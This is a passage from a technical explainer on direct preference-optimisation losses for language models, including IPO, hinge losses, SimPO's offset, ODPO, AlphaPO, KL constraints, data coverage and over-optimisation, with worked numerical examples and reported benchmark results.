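$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\text{gap}-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+\text{gap}^2\Big]=\Big(\text{gap}-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

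Dropping the constant gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\Big(\text{gap}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right]$$

The target $1/(2\tau)$ is halfway between $1/\tau$, from the order with label 1, and zero, from the order with label 0.

In the two-answer example, $\tau=0.1$ gives a target gap of 5. The current gap is 6, so the loss is 1 and training narrows the gap by lowering the preferred answer's log-probability and raising the rejected one's. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would keep widening the gap.

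### How IPO behaves on small problems

IPO uses the same target gap for every pair, but the fitted gaps can differ from it. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with one label for each pair. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two, so all three cannot equal the target of 5. The squared error is smallest when A leads B by 3.3, B leads C by 3.3 and A leads C by 6.7. These gaps are the differences in win rate divided by $\tau$, where A wins 5/6 of the time, B 1/2 and C 1/6, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

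If the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, the optimal IPO policy at $\tau=0.1$ chooses A 96.4% of the time, B 3.4% and C 0.1%. At $\tau=1$, the probabilities are 45%, 32% and 23%. Azar and colleagues trained a three-response policy on this dataset for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each setting. DPO converged to always choosing A at all values of $\tau$, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\tau$ increased.

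Conversely, they report that DPO pushes the probability of responses that never win a comparison to zero, regardless of $\tau$. Such responses are likely to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once.

Their last test used four responses with partly cyclical preferences. The fourth response beat each of the others 75% of the time. The first beat the second 99% of the time but lost to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% preference. But DPO's exact optimum should also favour the fourth if all pairs are compared equally often, because the Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by their average win rate. The fourth response has the highest, at 69% against 50% for the first. DPO may have favoured the first because of sampling or incomplete training.

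These experiments on small problems show that IPO's coefficient still controls the optimum when every label is certain, but none of them used a language model. In later tests by Meng and colleagues, IPO had a lower length-corrected win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings.

IPO controls the gap between two responses, but this doesn't always fix the probability of each one. The proof that IPO has a single optimum assumes that the dataset and the reference model cover the same set of responses. If a response never appears in the data, many policies have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the other responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly points out that IPO keeps the ratio of the two answers' probabilities near its reference value, but doesn't keep each probability near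 its own reference value.

### Hinge losses

A hinge loss is positive until the gap reaches a threshold and zero afterwards. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied one to human preferences shortly before DPO appeared:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC-HF}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The second term is ordinary supervised training on a target response, either an example from the SFT data or the best of the model's own samples. This term helps keep the policy near the SFT model without a second copy of the model in memory. The researchers set $\delta$ to 1, so the preferred response had to be at least $e\approx2.7$ times as likely as the rejected one.

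This version compares raw log-probabilities, so the hinge term in the two-answer example is $1+56-14=43$, mostly because the answers differ in length. The problem is probably smaller for summarising Reddit posts, the task Zhao and colleagues studied, because summaries are short and fairly similar in length.

Later versions often use log-ratios instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as $\max(0,\delta-\beta\cdot\text{gap})$ and shows how to select it with the "hinge" option in TRL, a widely used training library. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=1$, the loss reaches zero when the gap reaches 10, and the loss in the example is 0.4. Developers who choose this option after reading about SLiC-HF therefore get a different loss, which uses a reference model and omits the supervised term.

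Zhao and colleagues used a separate ranking model to compare their trained models' summaries with human-written ones. The SFT model won 45% of the comparisons. Training directly on existing human preferences raised this to 83%, and training on pairs of the model's own summaries, labelled by the ranking model, raised it to 86%. With the existing preferences, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer, and the researchers had to use the ranking model to choose a good checkpoint. They suspect this happened because the model was trained on summaries from other models. Requiring a minimum gap between the two responses didn't by itself stop the model's outputs from drifting.

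Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, try to make the approach to the floor smoother. They multiply a hinge with a threshold of 1.5 by a sigmoid centred on 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\max(0,\,1.5-\Delta)\cdot\sigma\big(-2.5\,(\Delta-1)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss is 1.39 at $\Delta=0$, 0.25 at $\Delta=1$ and zero from 1.5 onwards. Pairs that are nearly far enough apart get only a small push, whereas a plain hinge would push them at full strength until they reached the threshold. *SLIME* reports better results than DPO and SimPO, but it also adds two terms that control the absolute probabilities, so the results can't be attributed to the margin.

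### Generalized Preference Optimization

Tang and colleagues use the name Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) for their template, which applies a convex function $f$ to the scaled gap. They prove that, as with DPO, minimising any loss of this form over all policies gives the same policy as fitting a reward with that loss and then solving the RLHF objective.

The choice of $f$ determines what the implied reward measures. The implied reward is the Bradley–Terry reward when $f$ is the logistic function and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. When $f$ is the square, it is each response's average win rate plus a constant, which is another way to derive IPO.

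Tang and colleagues point out that, when no labels conflict, only an $f$ that becomes flat or turns upwards stops the policy from moving further. They list several functions from the statistics literature that had no counterpart among preference objectives at the time. The truncated square, $\max(0,1-z)^2$, behaves like IPO below the threshold and like a hinge above it, so it has IPO's smooth approach without its pull backwards. The exponential, $e^{-z}$, pushes about eight times as hard as the logistic on a pair with a gap of −20 at $\beta=0.1$, which makes it very sensitive to mislabelled pairs. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^z)^2$, goes the other way and gives badly misranked pairs little weight. (It is in the paper's list of convex losses, but a loss that levels off at 1 for misranked pairs can't be convex.)

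In a controlled experiment, Tang and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the length of training, then compared how the losses performed at different amounts of drift. The losses showed similar trade-offs, and they also gave similar results on a summarisation task after the researchers tuned $\beta$ for each one. The best $\beta$ differed considerably between losses, so a comparison that gives every loss the same $\beta$ may reflect the strength of the constraint more than the shape of the loss.

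Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, use "ΨPO" for losses that apply a convex function to the scaled gap and credit the framework to Azar and colleagues, but these losses are the GPO family. In the original ΨPO, $\Psi$ acts on preference probabilities in an objective that training maximises, whereas in GPO, $f$ acts on the gap in a loss that training minimises. For example, using the identity function as $\Psi$ gives IPO, but using it as $f$ gives a loss that falls as the gap becomes more negative, so training would favour the rejected responses.

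Papers also use different constants in the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues write the loss as $(\beta\cdot\text{gap}-1)^2$, with a target of $1/\beta$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes it as $(\beta\cdot\text{gap}-\tfrac12)^2$, with a target of $1/(2\beta)$, which matches the original when $\beta=\tau$. At $\beta=0.1$, the targets are 10 and 5, so training with the first version would widen the example's gap of 6 and the second would narrow it.

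### SimPO's offset

For SimPO's offset $\gamma$, Meng and colleagues recommend values between 0.5 and 1.5, with $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, the two-answer example gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(2\times(-1.4)-2\times(-1.4)-1\big)=-\log\sigma(-1)\approx1.313$$

The offset nearly doubles the loss, from 0.693, and raises the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.731.

The sigmoid's input is zero when the preferred answer's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by $\gamma/\beta=0.5$, which means the preferred answer's tokens are about 1.65 times as likely on average (using the geometric mean). If the rejected answer stayed at −1.4 per token, the preferred answer would have to rise to −0.9, which adds 20 to the log-probability of the whole 40-token answer. The loss keeps pushing the answers apart after the gap reaches 0.5, since the weight is one half there,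 0.269 at a gap of 1 and 0.047 at a gap of 2. So although Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a target reward margin, it isn't a target in the way that IPO's constant is.

Setting $\gamma$ to zero gave these results:

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base, SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Base, $\gamma=0$ | 16.8 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct, SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |
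| Mistral-Instruct, $\gamma=0$ | 30.9 | 34.2 | 20.5 |

The offset clearly helped Mistral-Base, but it made little difference to Mistral-Instruct. The two settings differ in both the starting model and the source of the preference pairs, so the ablation doesn't show why.

A larger offset isn't always better. As Meng and colleagues increased $\gamma$, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The average log-probability of preferred responses also declined. The researchers suggest there is a trade-off between separating the responses and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated. Higher ranking accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes better.

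SimPO's loss is also difficult to read as a preference model. If two responses have equal scores, $\sigma(-\gamma)$ with $\gamma=1$ gives each a 26.9% chance of being preferred. These chances add up to 54%, although one of the two must win. Meng and colleagues compare the offset $\gamma$ to home advantage, which Bradley–Terry models of sport use to favour the home team. But the home team is known before the match, while SimPO applies the offset against whichever response the rater chooses.

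*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) offers a better interpretation. It treats each response's perceived reward as its score plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability that one perceived reward exceeds the other. Subtracting $\gamma$ from the score difference in that formula gives the probability that it does so by more than $\gamma$. In the tied case, the missing 46% is the chance that neither response leads by more than $\gamma$.

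### Different offsets for different pairs

Amini and colleagues use this result to give each pair its own offset, because DPO's labels don't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to the other. A rater might barely prefer one polite answer to another but strongly prefer either to a toxic one. This information is sometimes available, as with Meta's Llama 2, whose raters chose between levels ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure".

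The method, ODPO, subtracts an offset that increases with the difference in score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\cdot\text{gap}-\Delta_r)\big],\qquad \Delta_r=\alpha\,f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w)-\text{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha=0$, the loss is ordinary DPO. Suppose $f$ is the identity, $\alpha=0.1$ and the preferred answer scores 9 out of 10. If the rejected answer scores 8, the offset is 0.1, and the gradient weight in the two-answer example rises only from 0.354 to 0.378. If the rejected answer scores 2, the offset is 0.7 and the weight rises to 0.525.

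ODPO adds the score difference to the loss without making it a target. As in DPO, if a pair's label is consistent, the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart however large the gap becomes. QRPO and REBEL, the regression methods that train on numerical scores, stop pushing at a finite gap.

In the main experiments, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and trained models to avoid toxic text. They plotted the average reward of each run against its KL divergence and looked for runs that no other run beat on both measures. The table gives the share of these runs that used ODPO.

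| Task | Training pairs | Share using ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 5,000 | 100% |
| Positive reviews | 7,500 | 66% |
| Positive reviews | 10,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 8,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 9,000 | 100% |
| Less toxic text | 10,000 | 57% |

On a summarisation task with human quality ratings, ODPO's average win rate against human-written summaries was also higher than DPO's.

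These results support using score differences when they are available, but they don't show that ODPO learns better from the same information, because DPO had only the labels. In the film-review experiment, the offsets came from the same classifier that measured the final reward, so they were more accurate than offsets from human ratings would usually be.

### AlphaPO: changing the score inside the margin

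Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep SimPO's constant $\gamma$ but change the score it applies to. In terms of the length-normalised probability $\bar\pi$, the AlphaPO score is

$$s_\alpha(x,y)=\beta\,\frac{1-\bar\pi^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

For small $\alpha$, $\bar\pi^{-\alpha}$ is approximately $1-\alpha\log\bar\pi$, so the score approaches $\beta\log\bar\pi$, which is SimPO's. At $\alpha=-1$ it is linear in the normalised probability. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the strength of the offset in ODPO.)

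The two answers in the example have the same average log-probability, so their AlphaPO scores are equal for any $\alpha$, and with $\gamma=1$ the loss is still 1.313. However, $\alpha$ changes the gap needed to overcome the offset $\gamma$. With $\beta=2$ and the rejected answer fixed at an average log-probability of −1.4 per token, the preferred answer's average must be higher by 0.50 under SimPO, 0.37 at $\alpha=0.25$ and 0.65 at $\alpha=-0.25$. With a positive $\alpha$, the required gap is even smaller when both answers are less likely.

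A large positive $\alpha$ makes the loss behave almost like a hinge. In a toy calculation by Gupta and colleagues, the gradient at $\alpha=2$ was about 383 when the rejected response was ahead and 0.00000002 when the preferred response was ahead. SimPO's gradients in the same two cases were 3.41 and 1.26. Large negative values of $\alpha$ weaken the gradient in both cases. In their experiments, a slightly positive $\alpha$ gave the best results.

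With preference pairs labelled by the reward model PairRM, AlphaPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7–10% higher than SimPO's in relative terms for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For Llama, the rate was 42.1% with SimPO and 45.4% with AlphaPO. For Gemma-2-9B the improvement was small, and SimPO and DPO did slightly better than AlphaPO on Arena-Hard. AlphaPO includes SimPO as a special case, and the researchers tuned $\alpha$ for each model, so we would expect some improvement from the extra setting alone.

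They also repeated the test of $\gamma$ and found the same rise and fall in win rate. Larger values of $\gamma$ led to longer answers, so a developer who raises it to improve the raw win rate could be rewarding length.

### Units of a margin

A margin of 1 means something different in each of these losses. It may apply to log-probabilities or log-ratios, to sums or averages, and before or after multiplication by $\beta$. The table shows the gap each constant requires in the two-answer example.

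| Loss and settings | What the gap compares | Gap required | Current gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, $\delta=1$ | Summed log-probabilities | 1 | −42 |
| Hinge on log-ratios, $\beta=0.1$, $\delta=1$ | Summed log-ratios | 10 | 6 |
| IPO, $\tau=0.1$ | Summed log-ratios | 5 | 6 |
| IPO with averages, $\tau=0.1$ | Log-ratios per token | 5 | 0.3 |
| ODPO, $\beta=0.1$, offset of 0.7 | Summed log-ratios | 7 | 6 |
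| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | Log-probabilities per token | 0.5 | 0 |

For ODPO and SimPO, "required" means the gap at which the sigmoid's input is zero.

In the version of IPO that sums log-ratios, the example has already passed the target, but in the version that averages them over tokens, the target is nearly 17 times the current gap and practically out of reach. The preferred answer's log-probability per token was −1.5 under the reference model and can't rise above zero, so its log-ratio per token can't exceed 1.5. To reach the target, the rejected answer's log-ratio per token would have to fall to −3.5 or lower, making the whole answer at least $e^{35}$ times less likely than under the reference model.

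Azar and colleagues define IPO with the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum of its token log-probabilities. Developers who copy $\tau$ from a paper therefore need to check whether their software sums the token log-ratios or averages them. If it averages them, $\tau=1$ gives a target of 0.5 per token, which is much closer to the values in the example.

### When a constant margin is wrong

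Any single constant treats a near-tie like a clear win. The effect depends on the type of margin. Suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and training continues until the gap settles. With the coefficient at 0.1 and no other data, it settles here:

| Share preferring answer A | DPO | Logistic with an offset of 1 | IPO | Hinge with $\delta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 10 |
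| 60% | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 90% | 22 | 31 | 4 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 56 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 5 | 10 or more |

IPO handles disagreement best here, since its gap is proportional to the size of the majority. The hinge produces the same gap for a 51% majority as for a 99% one. The offset enlarges every gap, the smallest ones proportionally most, and almost doubles the gap at 51%. Most datasets have too few labels per pair for these effects to occur directly. With one label, a near-tie falls in the last row, and only similar pairs with the opposite label can limit its gap.

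The objectives are harder to judge when pairs are mislabelled. Both IPO and the hinge limit the damage from one wrong label, because training on that pair alone would stop once the gap in favour of the worse answer reached 5 for IPO or 10 for the hinge. DPO has no such limit. If raters flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, IPO's target gap is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so a 20% flip rate reduces a target of 5 to 3 without changing which answer is ahead. But IPO's squared loss pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy ranks most strongly against their labels, and many of these may be mislabelled.

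Gupta and colleagues claim that SimPO's constant offset makes it more robust to noisy preferences than DPO. They reason that the constant replaces a term that varies with the reference model, which may be a poor guide, but they don't test this separately. The first table in this section offers some support for a different reason. DPO weights a pair with a gap of −20 7.4 times as heavily as one with a gap of +20, but an offset of 1 reduces that ratio to 3.5. Correct pairs therefore keep more of their influence, which is also how robust DPO compensates for false labels, although the offset still increases the push on every mislabelled pair.

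The clearest reason to vary the margin is that some errors do more harm than others. A wrong drug dose should require a larger gap than a clumsy phrase. ODPO can provide this if the scores reflect the harm, but raters who miss the dosing error may call the correct answer only "slightly better". Amini and colleagues point out that their loss matches the softmax margin, an older technique in which a cost function sets the penalty for each mistake. Developers could use such a function to set larger offsets for safety problems directly, but they would have to decide how much worse each kind of error is.

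A constant target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than $1/(2\tau)$ in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the rejected response. In the two-answer example, the reference model favours the rejected answer by 48. With $\tau=0.1$, meeting the target exactly would only reduce this to 43, and reversing the order would require $\tau$ below about 0.0104. Per token, the difference is 0.3, so a target of 0.5 on averaged log-ratios would reverse the order.

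## What the reference model limits and what it leaves free

Margins control the gap between two responses in the dataset. A trained model mostly writes responses that aren't in the dataset, and developers rely on the reference model to keep those from drifting too far. RLHF compares the policy with the reference model on responses the policy just generated, while DPO compares them only on responses stored in the dataset.

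### What beta controls

In RLHF, the training algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the reward of each response it samples. At $\beta=0.1$, if a response has become 55 times as likely as under the reference model (a log-ratio of 4), the algorithm subtracts 0.4 from its reward. Averaged over the policy's samples, this penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so raising the divergence by 1 improves the objective only if the average reward rises by more than $\beta$. If the policy starts writing some strange response often, the algorithm will sample that response and penalize it.

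In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the gap, so a larger $\beta$ makes training on a pair settle at a smaller gap. This usually means less drift, but the loss has no term that measures how far the policy has moved overall.

Raheja and Pochhi call DPO's constraint implicit and point out that it holds only at the optimal solution, so it doesn't actively limit the policy during training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that when each prompt has a single labelled pair, even the policies that minimise the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. Trained models still resemble their reference models in practice, which Hu and colleagues attribute to implicit constraints and subtle regularisation effects. Early stopping and weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, are common constraints of this kind.

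### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the data compare A with B but never mention C. Policies P and Q have both learned to prefer A:

| | A | B | C | Gap between A and B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.15 |
| Policy Q | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 0.75 |

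Both policies make A four times as likely as B, so their DPO losses are equal. At $\beta=1$, the loss for a label favouring A is 0.223, and if 80% of raters prefer A, both policies minimise the expected loss. But Q generates C three-quarters of the time, although no rater has compared C with another response.

DPO's derivation applies equally well to P and Q. Each is the optimal policy for a reward consistent with the labels, but C would beat A 38% of the time under P's reward and 88% of the time under Q's.

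A KL penalty on the policy's own samples does distinguish P from Q. At $\beta=1$, the penalty is 0.15 for P and 0.75 for Q, and most of Q's penalty comes from C, whose log-ratio is 1.32. Among all policies with a gap of ln 4, the divergence is smallest when C has a probability of about 0.23, so with even a small added penalty, the optimal policy would be close to P.

IPO and the hinge losses on log-ratios also depend only on the gap, so they can't distinguish P from Q. A pointwise loss can, because A's log-ratio is +0.47 under P and −0.69 under Q. Fixing the probabilities of A and B also fixes the probability of C, but only because C is the only unlabelled response. With a million unlabelled responses, it would fix their total probability but not how the policy divides it among them.

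Training would not necessarily arrive at Q. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each response, gradient descent on this pair would give A, B and C probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. A neural network shares its weights across responses, so updates for A and B also change C, and the DPO loss doesn't measure that change.

### Coverage

Whether stored responses can stand in for the policy's own depends on how well they cover what the policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise for data sampled from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant $C$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$, every prompt and every response,

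$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

In the three-response example, $C$ is 5, because a policy could put all its probability on response C, which has a reference probability of 0.2. The KL divergence can therefore never exceed ln 5, or about 1.6. For a language model, $C$ is at least $10^{47}$, because there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses and at least one must have a reference probability of $10^{-47}$ or less.

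Song and colleagues prove that, if global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall on the penalised objective is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward on responses from the reference model. They regard this kind of average accuracy as the best that supervised training can achieve, but the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF requires the implicit reward to be right for every response.

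If global coverage fails, a policy can have an accurate implicit reward on the data and still be arbitrarily bad. The proof uses three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. Suppose the reference model gives the other two a probability of 0.5 each, and the ideal policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Lowering both log-ratios by 0.1 produces a squared error on the data of only 0.01 at $\beta=1$, but the two probabilities fall to 0.724 and 0.181. The remaining 0.095 has to go to the third response, whose reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite.

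A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinite divergence is an idealisation. With a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ for the third response, the divergence would be about 4.2, compared with 0.19 for the ideal policy. The theorem guarantees that such a bad policy exists among those that fit the data, but not that training will find it. A similar argument applies to IPO, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it extends to other offline losses that contrast two responses.

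RLHF needs less from the data because its penalty limits the divergence directly. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, which pays no penalty. If the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$, the policy's average reward can exceed the reference model's by at most $2R$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

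With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the divergence is at most 20. The reference model then has to cover only the policies within this bound, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage.

This guarantee holds only if the reward model has bounded outputs, which developers can arrange by clipping them, and reinforcement learning finds the optimum. Sampling lets the penalty apply to whatever the policy writes, but it gives no new information about which responses people like, because the reward model learns from the same fixed labels as DPO.

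A bound on the KL divergence also allows large changes in the probability of rare responses. A policy could give 1% of its probability to a response that was $5\times10^{21}$ times less likely under the reference model, and the divergence would be only about 0.5. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore assume that the local coverage constant is reasonably small.

Their hybrid method, HyPO, adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step it computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples fresh responses from the policy and adds $\lambda$ times an estimate of the KL divergence. These responses need no labels or reward model. The penalty lowers the probability of sampled responses with a positive log-ratio and raises the probability of those with a negative one, so under policy Q it would lower the probability of C.

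They tested HyPO on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, using GPT-4 as the judge:

| | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in divergence is large compared with the variation across the three random seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviations were about 2.5 points. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training, although the researchers trained only the last four layers. HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's had in earlier work. HyPO is also less simple than DPO because it generates text during training.

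### Over-optimisation curves

More drift usually helps at first and then hurts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while optimising against the second model. Pushing the second model's score too high can lower the gold score, which is called over-optimisation.

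Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the same happens with DPO, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. For each model they used three losses (DPO, IPO and a hinge loss on log-ratios that they call SLiC) and seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

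For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs that allowed the most drift peaked about a quarter of the way through the single pass over the data, then got worse while the divergence kept rising. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest at a given $\beta$ and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest model did better, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation.

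Overall, IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$. This is consistent with the theoretical argument for a finite target, although the same $\beta$ can constrain some losses more than others.

The researchers fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

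When $b$ is positive, the curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they don't favour this formula.

For a given model size, neither a policy's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs nor its loss had a discernible relationship with its win rate, so neither worked well for monitoring the decline. The length penalty from R-DPO changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as drift increased, and the penalty may have made this pattern worse.

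Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task to see where the probability goes. Each response was a path through a tree, and the data contained one preference between two paths. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved a substantial share of the probability to paths that were in neither the preference data nor the supervised examples. The results varied a lot between repeated runs, as you would expect if many policies fit the data equally well.

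These 2024 results come from small models. The researchers repeated the main experiment with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic-HH and found similar curves for DPO and SLiC, but they lacked the computing power to test larger models. Later work on two proximal methods reports drift and its limits only for models of up to a billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the curves change with scale.

### Changing the divergence

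One group of remedies replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with another measure of drift. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) does this for a family of measures known as f-divergences and calls the result f-DPO. Let $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the ratio of the two probabilities. An f-divergence is the average of $f(u)$ over the reference model's responses, for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$. Maximising reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence, subject to the probabilities summing to 1, gives

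$$r(x,y)=\beta f'(u)+c(x)$$

The constant $c(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as the normaliser does in DPO. The loss is therefore the DPO loss with $f'(u)$ in place of the log-ratio. This requires that $f'(u)$ tends to $-\infty$ as $u$ approaches zero. Otherwise the optimal policy may give some responses zero probability, and the formula fails for those responses.

The KL divergence used so far, called "reverse KL", averages over the policy's responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each model with the average of the two. The next table gives the gap between A and B for policies P and Q under each score, leaving out constants. The last row combines KL with the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence.

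| Divergence | Score | Gap under P | Gap under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | $\log u$ | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 1.88 | 6.00 |
| $\chi^2$ plus reverse KL | $u+\log u$ | 2.59 | 1.76 |

If every label favours A, a larger gap means a lower loss. The Jensen–Shannon and forward KL versions give the lower loss to Q, the policy that has drifted further, and only the $\chi^2$ version gives it to P. The divergence in the derivation describes the ideal optimum, but the loss on a few stored responses may push the policy in a different direction. None of the four scores measures C.

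*Beyond Reverse KL* reports that reverse KL usually gives the best alignment but the least varied output, and that other divergences let developers trade some alignment for more variety. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Shunyu Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL's tendency to concentrate on a few highly rated kinds of response. The evidence for f-DPO is therefore mainly about diversity and does not guarantee protection against over-optimisation.

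The $\chi^2$ version does aim at such a guarantee. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak a penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of $u$. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows with $u$ itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\Big)$$

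The earlier policy that gave 1% of its probability to an extremely rare response has a KL divergence of about 0.5 but a $\chi^2$ divergence above $10^{19}$. The average in the formula is also a standard measure of how poorly the data cover a policy, so penalising it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

$\chi^2$ alone fails the condition on $f'$ because its derivative, $u-1$, never falls below −1. Huang and colleagues therefore add reverse KL, which gives the score $u+\log u$. Their method, $\chi$PO, is DPO with $\log u$ replaced by $u+\log u$. The change matters most when a response needs a high score. To reach a score of 30, $u$ must be about $10^{13}$ with $\log u$, but only about 27 with $u+\log u$.

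Under the guarantee, the number of pairs $\chi$PO needs to match any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy alone, so $\chi$PO should never end up much worse than the reference model. Theoretical results for DPO and PPO in a simplified setting depend instead on the worst-covered policy. The proof for $\chi$PO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are bounded and that both responses in each pair come from the reference model. Many public datasets break the last assumption because they contain responses from other models. Huang and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible for preferences that no reward can represent, such as cycles.

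Huang and colleagues also examine a simpler remedy, which adds to DPO a supervised loss on responses from the reference model. Earlier proofs that this prevents over-optimisation assume that the set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Language models don't satisfy this assumption, and the paper shows that the guarantee fails without it.

### Updating the reference model

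Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed in 2024 to update the reference model during training, either by copying the current policy into it at intervals or by blending in a little of the policy's weights after every step.

Copying the current policy into the reference model resets every log-ratio to zero. In the two-answer example, the gap drops from 6 to 0 and the gradient weight at $\beta=0.1$ rises from 0.354 to 0.5, so the pair has more influence on training again. Each round limits the gap only relative to the latest copy, so three rounds that each reach a gap of 6 add up to a gap of 18 relative to the original model.

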